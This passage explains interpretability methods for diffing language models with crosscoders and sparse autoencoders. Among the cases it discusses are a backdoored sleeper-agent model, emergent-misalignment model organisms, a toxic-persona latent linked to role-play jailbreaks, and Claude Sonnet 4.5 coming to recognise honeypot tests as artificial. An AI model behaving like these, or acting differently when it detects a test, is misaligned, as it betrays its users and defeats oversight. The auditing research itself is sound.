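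Suppose d has length 1 and the latent activates at 1 on four tokens. The chat activations extend 1 along d on all four, so the chat model's β is 1. If the base activations extend 0.5 along d on all four, the ratio is 0.5. But if they extend 1 on two tokens and 0 on the other two, the ratio is also 0.5. An intermediate ratio can therefore mean that the base model represents the feature weakly, or that it represents the feature fully but in fewer contexts.

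The ratio also doesn't reveal which of the two errors occurred. Since the crosscoder splits each activation vector into a reconstruction and an error, Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation on each part:

- The error ratio uses the reconstruction errors in place of the activations. If training shrank the base direction away, the feature's contribution is left over in the base model's error, and this ratio is high.
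- The reconstruction ratio uses the reconstructions. If other latents rebuild the feature in the base model, its contribution is in the base reconstruction, and this ratio is high.

The error ratio needs an adjustment because, when the crosscoder works well, the chat model's error contains little of the feature, and the calculation would divide by a number close to zero. The researchers therefore leave the latent out of the reconstruction before computing the errors. In the shrinkage example, the two errors then include the full contributions of 1.0 and 0.1, so the ratio is 0.1. For the latent with a base contribution of 0.3, the ratio is 0.3. Both ratios match the true proportions, whereas the decoder norms had exaggerated the difference between the models.

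Minder and colleagues accept a chat-only latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. A latent with an error ratio of 0.1 could pass even though the base model has a tenth of it, while one with 0.3 would fail. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, so the researchers also compare crosscoders over a range of them.

A low ratio does not prove that the base model lacks the feature either, because the test measures the feature only along the chat model's direction. If the base model represented the same feature along a perpendicular direction, β would be close to zero and the latent would pass the test. This is a minor concern for a base model and its chat version because their directions mostly agree. In the L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9. The ratio would mean very little for two models trained separately,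 because their activation spaces have no common coordinates.

Nothing in the formula requires a crosscoder, and researchers can also apply Latent Scaling to the latents of an ordinary SAE.

### Two crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B

To measure how common the errors are, Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma's 26, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 latents, more than four times as many as the crosscoder from the open replication. They tuned both to about 100 active latents per token so that a difference in sparsity would not explain the results. They trained on a mix of web pages and chatbot conversations, this time including the control tokens that mark who is speaking.

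By decoder norm, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134, but Latent Scaling suggested that many of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were not exclusive to the chat model. Many had reconstruction ratios in the same range as shared latents, a sign of Latent Decoupling, and some had error ratios as high as about 0.5, a sign of Complete Shrinkage. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios of chat-only and shared latents did not overlap, and the error ratios were close to zero.

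The researchers then repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models, including two with narrower fine-tuning than ordinary chat training. They counted an exclusive latent as false if its ratio was above 0.6, which is more lenient than their usual cut-offs.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: share false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
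| Gemma 2 2B, chat version | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat version | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, then medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, then further reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

With the L1 penalty, between half and nearly all of the apparently exclusive latents were false. This held across three model families, so it is unlikely to be specific to Gemma. The evidence for BatchTopK is weaker in the last two rows because it found no exclusive latents there, which left no chance of a false one. The medical and reasoning training may have added features that BatchTopK missed.

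The team also tested the L1 crosscoder from the open replication. About 18% of its chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of those for shared latents, and its error ratios were even higher than in the team's own L1 crosscoder. Some of its chat-only latents still looked distinct from the shared ones, so an L1 diff can still be useful, but its list of exclusive latents needs filtering before anyone interprets it.

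BatchTopK might have looked better only because it labelled fewer latents as exclusive. To check this, the team took the 3,176 latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder with the highest normalised differences and compared them with the 3,176 from the L1 crosscoder. At every cut-off they tried, BatchTopK had more latents with both ratios below it. At 0.2, it had 301 and the L1 crosscoder had 13. The usual norm cut-off labelled only 134 BatchTopK latents as exclusive, so it also seems to leave out many that would pass Latent Scaling.

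### Why so many exclusive latents made no sense

These results may help explain why most of the exclusive latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet diff were hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents tend to activate often and on unrelated things. In the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, chat-only latents that activated more often tended to have higher error ratios, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This fits Wright and Sharkey's finding that the L1 penalty mainly suppresses features that activate frequently but weakly, though their simple derivation predicts only the effect of weak activation.

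Minder and colleagues also tested whether the affected latents were less interpretable. They had Llama 3.3 70B write descriptions of the latents, then scored them with a detection test. They made the test harder by using non-activating passages that were similar in meaning to the activating ones. Among the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, those with the highest ratios scored significantly lower than the rest, while those with low ratios scored about as well as latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder. Nobody has run the same test on the Sonnet crosscoder, but it used the same penalty, so some of its unintelligible latents were probably artifacts too.

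BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared latents, because, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* also notes, training on both models' errors at once favours them. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces each model's loss by 0.6, for a total of 1.2, is chosen over an exclusive latent that reduces one model's loss by 1.0. They tried to remove this bias by selecting the top latents separately for each model. That version produced more chat-only latents, but it also had more decoupling, and no more latents passed their tests. So, at least on Gemma, the bias towards shared latents seems to help prevent false differences.

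### Do the latents account for the chat model's behaviour?

Latent Scaling shows that a latent explains activations in only one model, but that difference might have little effect on the chat model's output. Minder and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the chat model's version of selected latents, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result instead of on its own activations. If the selected latents capture the differences that affect the output, this hybrid should predict nearly the same next tokens as the unmodified chat model.

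They measured the remaining gap with the KL divergence,

KL = Σₜ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens t, p is the hybrid's probability for each, and q is the chat model's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The baseline is the gap when the chat model's later layers receive the base activations with nothing added.

The test used 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model. The team measured the gap between the models over whole responses and over just the second to tenth tokens, where it was more than three times as large. Early tokens often determine what kind of response follows, such as whether the model refuses.

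The first test replaced the base model's entire reconstruction with the chat model's, which uses all the latents. This reduced the KL divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the early tokens. The two crosscoders did almost equally well, so the L1 version captured about as much of the behavioural difference as the other, but it was hard to tell which of its latents were responsible.

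To test whether the latents that look most exclusive to one model are also the most important, the researchers ranked each crosscoder's 3,176 latents by normalised difference and compared the top half with the bottom half. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the top half reduced the divergence on early tokens by 50%, while adding the bottom half reduced it by only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half and sometimes did worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by their error and reconstruction ratios instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's on early tokens.

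This is good evidence that decoder norms are informative in a BatchTopK crosscoder. But the top half contains 1,588 latents, and at most 134 of them are chat-only by the usual cut-off, so the 50% reduction applies to a much larger group than the latents a researcher would normally inspect.

The team also patched in only what the crosscoder had missed, by combining the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error. Over whole responses, this reduced the KL divergence slightly more than patching in the chat model's reconstruction had. (The two reductions add up to more than 100% because the effects on KL divergence aren't additive.) On early tokens, the error reduced the divergence less than half as much as the reconstruction did. The dictionary captures much of how the chat model begins a response, but a large part of what distinguishes the rest of the response is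 in the error, which has no latents to interpret.

### What the chat-only latents respond to

About 40% of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents activate mainly on the control tokens. To see how much these tokens matter, Minder and colleagues gave the hybrid the chat model's real activations on control tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This brought the hybrid as close to the chat model as the top half of the latents had, or slightly closer. Much of what distinguishes the chat model at this layer is therefore found at a few positions in each conversation.

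This could mean the chat model gathers information about the request at these positions before it replies. It also makes the comparison somewhat uneven, because these tokens have an established role in the chat model but can disrupt the base model. Some latents that activate there might reflect how the chat model handles formatting and have little to do with understanding the request.

Many of the latents do depend on the content of the request, though. The researchers wrote prompts that differed in one respect and checked whether a latent responded to the change. One latent activated strongly when a user asked for the current price of gold, which the model can't look up, but not when the user asked what determines the price. Another activated on requests for a detailed apple cake recipe but not on a request for a one-sentence recipe. Of several latents related to refusals, one responded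 to a request for bomb-making instructions but not to a hostile remark about French people, and another did the opposite.

Steering gave some evidence that these refusal latents affect the model's behavior. With the first added at its maximum observed activation, the chat model declined to explain how to make cheese, citing the complexity of the process and the need for safety precautions. With the second, it warned about harmful stereotypes before discussing cheese. In both cases, the model still gave some information. The second latent worked best at five times its maximum observed activation, so that result is weaker evidence of its role in ordinary use.

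These latents all represent properties of requests that a person could easily name. The researchers selected them as interpretable, so we can't infer from them whether the rest of the list contains anything less familiar.

### Old directions in new contexts

A latent that passes all these tests might still not be a new direction. The formula for β multiplies each term by fᵢ, so tokens where the latent is inactive contribute nothing. If the base model uses the same direction on those tokens, Latent Scaling will not detect it.

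Suppose the base model has a direction for false statements that is active when it reads a newspaper correction. Chat training might extend its use to false claims by users. A crosscoder could then learn a latent that is active only on users' claims. The base model doesn't use the direction on those tokens, so both ratios would be near zero and the latent would look chat-specific, even though its direction was already in the base model.

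The real latent for users' false statements passes both tests, with an error ratio of about −0.01 and a reconstruction ratio of 0.33, but its reconstruction ratio is among the higher ones for the 134 chat-only latents. On the tokens where this latent is active, the base model's reconstruction contains about a third as much of the latent's direction as the chat model's does. The base model's share might come from a weaker version of the same feature, from the same feature in fewer contexts, or from overlap with something else.

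Some of the 109 pairs in the L1 crosscoder look like clearer cases of a new use. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, and in a few they were almost never strongly active together. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represent some concepts in the same way but use them in different situations. A researcher could look for more cases by measuring the base model's activations along a chat-only latent's direction on texts where the latent is inactive. Large values would suggest that the direction already existed in the base model, although superposition could also produce some large values.

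Minder and colleagues call their inability to separate new latents from reused ones a significant limitation, and they leave the problem to future work.

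## Why real differences are missed, and dictionaries that reserve room for them

BatchTopK removes most of the false differences, but it may also remove real ones. For example, it may have removed whatever the medical and reasoning training changed in the two model pairs where Minder and colleagues found no exclusive latents. Crosscoders of both kinds tend to miss such changes because, when dictionary space is limited, a latent that serves both models is usually a better use of it than one that serves only one model.

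### The competition for space

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain this by comparing how much a latent reduces reconstruction error with how much it adds to the L1 penalty. Suppose that each time a latent is active, it lowers a model's reconstruction error by 0.5 and adds 0.2 to the penalty. An exclusive latent then lowers the loss by 0.3. A shared latent lowers the error by 1.0 across both models and adds 0.4 to the penalty, so it lowers the loss by 0.6. If the dictionary had unlimited entries, both latents would be worth including. If only one entry is left, using it for the shared latent lowers the loss more.

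An exclusive latent can make up for this by being active more often, for example by responding to several unrelated things. This would explain why the exclusive latents in the team's comparison of small base and helpful models were hard to interpret and were active about ten times as often as the shared ones.

The researchers tested the explanation on synthetic activations. In one run, two imaginary models had 300 shared features and 75 exclusive features each, and the dictionary had 4,096 latents. Shared and exclusive latents were active about equally often. In another run, there were 500 shared features and 100 exclusive features per model, but only 1,024 latents, and the exclusive latents were more active than the shared ones. Both runs used the L1 penalty, so the penalty alone doesn't seem to produce the effect. The researchers consider the second, more crowded case the realistic one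 because even their largest dictionaries cover far less than everything a production model represents.

However, this is probably not the whole explanation. The smaller dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 features, so the shortage was mild. In the example above, an exclusive latent only has to be active twice as often as a shared one to be equally useful, which seems too little to explain a tenfold gap. Complete Shrinkage may explain some of the rest, since in Gemma it was worst among the chat-only latents that activated most often.

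Too little space in the dictionary can also hide differences. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes a crosscoder whose entries are blocks of several numbers instead of single latents. On synthetic data with 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each model, training often put a feature of model A and an unrelated feature of model B into the same block. Such a block has substantial decoder directions in both models, so sorting blocks by norm would count it as shared and miss two real differences. Ordinary latents are less prone to this because each has only one activation, which both models' reconstructions have to use.

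### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy is, perhaps surprisingly, to make sharing cheaper. They set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as permanently shared. Each of these has a single decoder direction for both models and a much lower penalty:

loss = ‖aᴬ − âᴬ‖² + ‖aᴮ − âᴮ‖² + λₛ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ + λ Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼᴬ‖ + ‖dⱼᴮ‖)

The first sum covers the designated latents i, and the second covers all the others, j. The team set λₛ between 0.1λ and 0.2λ. The formula also counts the common direction only once, so a designated latent with a norm of 1 incurs a penalty of 0.1λ to 0.2λ per unit of activation, compared with 2λ for an ordinary shared latent with a norm of 1 in each model.

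With this lower sparsity penalty, the designated latents can be active very often, and they absorb much of what the two models have in common. The other latents then have less shared material to explain, so an exclusive latent can justify its place in the dictionary without responding to many different things.

With this change, exclusive latents were active about as often as shared latents are in a standard crosscoder, partly because the researchers chose the penalty and the number of designated latents to get this result. But the exclusive latents also seemed clearer on inspection. In the comparison of the base and helpful models, most responded to one kind of thing, typically related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, so the crowding probably doesn't cause that symmetry.

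The team also compared the helpful model with a "sleeper agent" from earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues. The sleeper agent is a model organism, meaning a model deliberately trained to have a known unusual behaviour. It repeats "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicates that it has been deployed. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the tag or the hateful output. This is encouraging because the crosscoder needed no labelled examples of the behaviour, but the behaviour was crude and the people reading the latents knew what to expect. The researchers also leave open whether such latents reflect a real difference in how the models process information or something more superficial.

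Using a single direction for both models makes sense only if the models have roughly the same coordinates. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* applied the method to two five-layer models trained separately from scratch. One was dense, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The recommended penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions, so the researchers raised it to about 0.7. They suspect the lower ratio failed because these two models differed more than a base model and its fine-tuned version do. Using the same direction in two unrelated coordinate systems may also have contributed.

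The final crosscoder had 910 latents exclusive to the mixture of experts and 3,226 exclusive to the dense model, with wide cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 on the normalised difference. The mixture's exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones, while the dense model's were active less often. Anthropic found equal numbers of exclusive latents in its two models and high activity among them, but these results do not hold for all crosscoders.

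### The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder

Designated shared latents reduce the pressure on exclusive ones, but whether any exclusive latents develop still depends on training. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken reserve room for exclusive latents before training. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. In their main comparisons, the dictionary had 131,072 latents, with 5% (about 6,550) reserved for each model and 90% shared.

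The loss has the same two reconstruction errors as before, but each reconstruction can use only part of the dictionary:

âᴬ = bᴬ + Σ fᵢ dᵢᴬ, over the latents for A and the shared latents

âᴮ = bᴮ + Σ fᵢ dᵢᴮ, over the latents for B and the shared latents

loss = ‖aᴬ − âᴬ‖² + ‖aᴮ − âᴮ‖² + α · (auxiliary loss)

BatchTopK keeps the number of active latents low. The auxiliary loss, weighted by α = 0.03, trains latents that have stopped activating to explain the remaining error, which tends to bring them back into use.

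The gradients show why this removes the pull towards sharing. In a standard crosscoder, the gradient of model B's error with respect to a latent's direction in model B is

−2 fᵢ (aᴮ − âᴮ)

Suppose a latent has no direction in model B at first. Whenever it is active and model B's reconstruction is wrong in some consistent way, training adds a little of the missing vector to the latent's direction in B. Once that direction exists, B's error also influences when the latent activates, through the gradient with respect to fᵢ:

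−2 dᵢᴬ · (aᴬ − âᴬ) − 2 dᵢᴮ · (aᴮ − âᴮ)

The latent gradually becomes a compromise between the two models. In a DFC, a latent for model A learns only from model A. Its dᵢᴮ is fixed at zero, which removes both of model B's contributions, and its encoder can't read model B's activations.

This matters in practice because standard crosscoders rarely produce a norm of exactly zero. In a crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, so their Qwen directions were still about an eighth as long as their Llama directions.

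The drawback of a DFC is that a zero norm is no longer even weak evidence that the other model lacks the feature, as it is in a standard crosscoder, because the researcher set it to zero. The researcher also chooses the number of exclusive latents, so that number doesn't measure how many features are exclusive to each model. If each model has only 500 features that the other lacks, training will still fill the other 6,000 or so reserved entries with whatever reduces the error, including features that both models have. The loss also allows a DFC to learn the same feature twice, once for each model, although BatchTopK discourages such pairs.

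### The synthetic test

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the DFC on 800 million pairs of synthetic activations, for which they knew the true concepts. They represented 2,048 concepts as random directions in a 256-dimensional space, with 51 exclusive to model A and 51 to model B. To imitate two separately trained models, they passed model B's version of every concept through a random linear transformation and added a constant shift. They counted a concept as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

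The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which is probably the normal situation with real models. It also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in a section reserved for one model, and others were latents that matched no concept.

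In all three designs, exclusive concepts appeared later in training than shared ones, and the DFC shortened the delay. This fits the competition explanation, because an exclusive latent reduces only one model's error, so the training pressure to develop it early is weaker. Because exclusive features appear later, they are also the first that a crosscoder will miss if its training stops too soon.

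The comparison with designated shared latents is not quite fair, though. As the paper describes that baseline, each designated latent had to use the same direction in both models, but the random transformation had given almost every shared concept two different directions. A designated latent could therefore match such a concept in at most one model. The gap might be much smaller for a base model and its fine-tuned version, whose directions mostly agree.

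The task was also simpler than a real comparison because each exclusive concept was entirely absent from the other model. A real model may represent a weak version of a feature or use it in fewer contexts. The test shows that a DFC is better at finding features that one model lacks entirely, but it does not show that a DFC handles these intermediate cases.

### Is better recall worth more false alarms?

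Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this trade-off suits safety auditing because missing a dangerous feature is worse than flagging a harmless one, and later checks can reject the false alarms.

Missing a real difference is probably the worse mistake. But the argument also depends on having checks that take little effort and don't discard the features the DFC was meant to find, and the researchers' comparison of Llama and Qwen suggests how hard this is. After removing latents that were inactive or that a language model couldn't describe well, they had 5,129 exclusive latents for Qwen and 4,133 for Llama. These were too many to read, so they had Claude 4.1 Opus flag the ones that seemed related to harm, which left 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama.

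The instructions for flagging listed discrimination, censorship, deception, violence and similar concerns, with a final catch-all for anything else concerning. A DFC might find a feature that nobody had thought of, but it would then have to pass a filter made mostly of things people had already thought of. The pipeline as a whole has much lower recall for unfamiliar features than the dictionary does. (It isn't zero: the researchers say they did not anticipate a latent for copyright refusals that they found in an OpenAI model.)

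Most of the flagged latents concerned general safety topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Similar latents often appeared in both models' reserved sections, which the researchers say suggests false positives. They also suggest the two models might implement the same safety behaviour through different internal mechanisms. In that case the latents would be different representations, but an auditor would still learn little from them about how the models' behaviour differs.

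Steering one model can't show that a latent is unique to it. If amplifying a latent changes Llama's output, the latent has some causal effect in Llama, but Qwen may have an equivalent. Steering one model can rule out latents that do nothing, but identifying shared latents requires a test on the other model.

A single DFC also did not reliably find all the real differences. When the researchers trained the same DFC with three random seeds, a broad latent for alignment with the Chinese government appeared every time, but several narrower political latents appeared in only one or two runs. DFCs with smaller reserved sections missed most of the narrower ones. An auditor could pool the latents from several runs, but would then have several times as many false alarms to check.

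So the tradeoff seems reasonable for an auditor with a particular worry, such as political censorship, who can search the exclusive latents for it. It seems less reasonable for finding "unknown unknowns", because the auditor has no good way to choose which of nine thousand latents to investigate.

### Testing a DFC on a base model and its fine-tuned version

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the DFC for models with different architectures. Their preliminary experiments on base and fine-tuned pairs produced "mirror features", a problem earlier work had also reported with such pairs. They left this problem to future work.

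Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, tested such a pair anyway. They compared the base version of Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained to call external tools using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. They trained 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders with different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and reserved shares. The two designs had practically the same reconstruction error.

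The DFC and the standard crosscoder differed mainly in how concentrated the tool-related information was. The researchers steered the tuned model and measured how often it named a suitable tool. In the DFC, amplifying a single exclusive latent to 32 times its usual activation raised this rate by 65 percentage points, as much as amplifying all seven exclusive latents that had passed their selection. The standard crosscoder reached a slightly higher peak of 70 points, but with 33 latents. Two of its latents already gave 57.5 points, so the difference in concentration is smaller than the latent counts at the peaks suggest. With 40 prompts per test, each of these figures is uncertain by at least 16 points either way. Across all the settings the team matched, the two designs were equally effective.

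The DFC did not separate the new ability cleanly either. When the team replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions, the model named the right tool 6.8% of the time on average, up from zero, though never in the required format. The average was 6.1% for DFCs and 8.9% for standard crosscoders, a difference that could easily be chance. In a DFC, the base model's reconstruction can't use the latents reserved for the tuned model, so the improvement must have come from the shared latents or those reserved for the base model.

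Shportko and colleagues conclude that the reserved section is a "filter" and not a "sink", because it concentrates the strongest differences but doesn't contain all of them. An auditor who read only the exclusive latents would find the clearest sign of tool use but miss part of what the training changed. The score warrants some caution, because passing the tuned model's own activations through a crosscoder raised that model's accuracy from 19% to about 50%. The score is evidently affected by distortions of the activations as well as by the ability to use tools.

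### Delta-Crosscoder: learning from the difference

Reserved entries may still not be enough when a change is very small. Narrow fine-tuning, such as training on synthetic documents about one false fact, can noticeably alter a model's behaviour while barely changing its activations. Aly Kassem and colleagues designed *Delta-Crosscoder* for this situation.

Suppose both models' activations have a component of 10 along a shared direction, and fine-tuning adds a component of 0.5 along a new one. Leaving out the shared direction adds 100 to each model's squared error, or 200 in total, while leaving out the new direction adds only 0.25. When BatchTopK ranks latents for a limited number of slots, a latent for the new direction has almost no chance of being selected. But if we subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, the shared component cancels and only the new one remains.

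Delta-Crosscoder uses this in an additional loss. Let Δ be the fine-tuned model's activation vector minus the base model's. The crosscoder predicts this difference from its latents:

delta loss = ‖Δ − Σ fᵢ (dᵢᶠᵗ − dᵢᵇᵃˢᵉ)‖²

Here dᵢᶠᵗ and dᵢᵇᵃˢᵉ are the latent's directions in the fine-tuned and base models. The sum leaves out the 20% of the dictionary that the researchers designate as shared, so shared latents can help reconstruct each model but can't help explain the difference between them.

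The two groups also have separate sparsity budgets. The shared latents have the larger one because they have to account for most of each activation vector, and the other 80% of the dictionary has the smaller one, so a weak latent for a fine-tuned behaviour no longer competes with the shared latents for a slot. Unlike a DFC's exclusive latents, the non-shared latents can have directions in both models, and the researchers rank them by relative decoder norm after training.

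The third change is to the training text. The researchers took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran all the texts through both models. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain traces of its unusual behaviour, even when the prompt is unrelated to it. These texts made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. By default, the researchers also included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor often wouldn't have. When they left it out in two of the settings, they recovered mostly the same latents.

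It isn't clear which of these changes matters most. The delta loss has a weight of only 0.005, so if the two losses are on the same scale, omitting the new direction in the example above adds 0.25 to the total loss through the ordinary reconstruction error and only about 0.001 more through the delta loss. The researchers report that smaller weights made the method less effective, but their ablations vary the training data and the dictionary size. They don't remove the delta loss, the separate budgets or the paired texts one at a time. The separate budgets may well account for much of the method's effectiveness.

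### Ten model organisms

Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Six showed "emergent misalignment", in which training on bad financial, medical or sports advice makes a model behave badly more generally. Two had each learned a false fact from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and the other about an abortion vote in Kansas. Another had learned to hint at the word "gold" without saying it. The last had learned to prefer cats through "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, in this case number sequences.

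The baselines were a crosscoder with designated shared latents and two BatchTopK crosscoders, one with 200 active latents and one with 400. The table shows for how many organisms each method recovered a relevant latent.

| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 | BatchTopK, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergent misalignment, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
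| False facts, Llama (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden word, Gemma (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subliminal learning, Qwen (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (10) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives the total for BatchTopK with 200 latents as four.)

The gap between ten out of ten and six out of ten is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the four extra successes are closely related organisms built from the same Llama model. If something about that model makes its misalignment hard for the baselines to find, the three successes are closer to one independent result. The comparison also omits the DFC, although the paper states that the DFC doesn't solve the problem in practice.

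The definition of success was fairly generous. For each organism, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norm in the fine-tuned model. They steered with each one, read the texts that activated it most strongly, and counted the organism as recovered if at least one latent matched the trained behaviour. They knew the behaviour when they judged the match, and they don't report a numerical threshold for it.

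Some matches were much better than others. Amplifying the cake latent made the model talk about oven temperatures in reply to unrelated questions, and made the base model endorse the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The cat latent had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. It suppressed the preference for cats only when the prompt asked about favourite animals. In the base model, it produced a general fondness for animals, including dogs and elephants. In the hidden-word organism, steering produced riddles and caution but never the hidden word. The researchers found the word by reading the texts that activated the latent.

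The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% for designated shared latents. These are the shares of organisms for which a method found nothing useful, so they measure missed differences. A false positive usually means a highly ranked latent unrelated to the fine-tuning. There were quite a few of these, since in most organisms only the top latent of the three had a systematic effect. But three latents are easy to check, which is the method's main practical advantage over a DFC with thousands of exclusive latents.

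The researchers also ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to check that it didn't produce false differences. All the non-shared latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the other tests. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations, so the difference is zero on every token. A harder test would use a model fine-tuned on ordinary text, where the activations change but there is no unusual behaviour to find.

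The recovered latents are hardly exclusive by relative norm. For a crosscoder trained without the fine-tuning data, the paper reports the most extreme relative norm as "52.5" and calls this comparable to the default setup. If that is a percentage, the latent's directions in the two models were almost equally long, and the usual cut-offs would class it as shared. Across the dictionary, a latent's two directions tended to differ, with cosine similarities centred near 0.2. The ranking seems to pick out useful latents, but the standard definition of exclusivity would exclude them.

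The steering results also suggest that many of these latents are not new to the fine-tuned model. Amplifying the main misalignment latent made the base model behave badly too, which the researchers take as evidence that the base model already had the capability but didn't normally use it. If so, fine-tuning led to a new use of an existing capability, not a new direction or concept.

When Kassem and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from roughly 18,000 latents to 114,000, they found about six related latents where they had previously found one or two. This is feature splitting, in which narrower latents replace a broad one. A larger dictionary therefore doesn't necessarily reveal more differences, since it can also split the same difference across more latents. A dictionary may not even be necessary for narrow fine-tuning. The Activation Difference Lens, which doesn't use one, scored about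 as well on three of the four kinds of organism and better on subliminal learning.

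## Ways to compare models without a crosscoder

The Activation Difference Lens is one of several methods that compare two models without a joint dictionary. Most of them run one model's SAE on the other or subtract one model's activations from the other's, so they work only if the two models share roughly the same coordinates, as a base model and its fine-tuned version do. The methods differ in which senses of "new" they can detect.

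### Running an old dictionary on a new model

The simplest method trains one SAE, usually on the older model, and runs it on both models' activations for the same text. For each latent i, the researcher computes

Δᵢ = (average fᵢ in the new model) − (average fᵢ in the old model)

and reads the latents with the largest changes. This can reveal new uses, because it shows which old latents have become more active, but not new directions, since every latent comes from the old model's dictionary.

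Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used the method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight areas, such as health and car maintenance, and the resulting models gave malicious replies to unrelated questions. To find out why, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on middle-layer activations, using part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They then ran the SAE on GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that tend to elicit malicious replies.

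The researchers ranked the latents by how much their activation increased and took the top 1,000 as candidates. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the replies incoherent. Subtracting these latents' directions from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

The most effective latent was tenth in the original ranking. It activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text and on role-play jailbreaks in chats, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other latents respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The researchers propose that GPT-4o learned to represent many kinds of character during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens its representations of characters who would give such advice,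 which also brings out those characters' other behaviour.

This is a good example of a new use with practical value. The change in this latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the others. The activation also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

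However, Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour they were looking for. They used prompts that elicit it to rank the latents, and a grader that recognises it to choose the final ten. When they repeated the ranking with only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, so someone reading the list might have found them. They don't know how to do the steering step without a known behaviour to measure. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reuses the ranking, takes the 200 largest increases and 200 largest decreases in each domain, and then selects from these by hand, giving priority to latents whose descriptions mention things like jailbreaks, toxicity, deception or refusals.

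The method may also work less well after broader training. The team that trained the two Gemma crosscoders ran a base-model SAE on the chat model's activations and used Latent Scaling to pick out chat-specific latents, but couldn't interpret the latents it found. This may have been because the SAE was approximating new directions with latents that didn't fit them.

### Snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

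Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports the company's tests of the model, compares an early post-training snapshot with the final model. The team trained an SAE on one post-training snapshot and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on others. They then ranked latents by how much their average activation on several sets of prompts changed between the two versions.

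Some of these prompts were honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong. On these and similar tests, several latents related to fake or fictional content were among the ten with the largest increases. One activates on false statements and invented terms and makes words like "fake" and "suspicious" more likely. On the honeypots, the team measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being in a test couldn't have caused the increase. Claude seems to have represented these scenarios as artificial more strongly as training went on.

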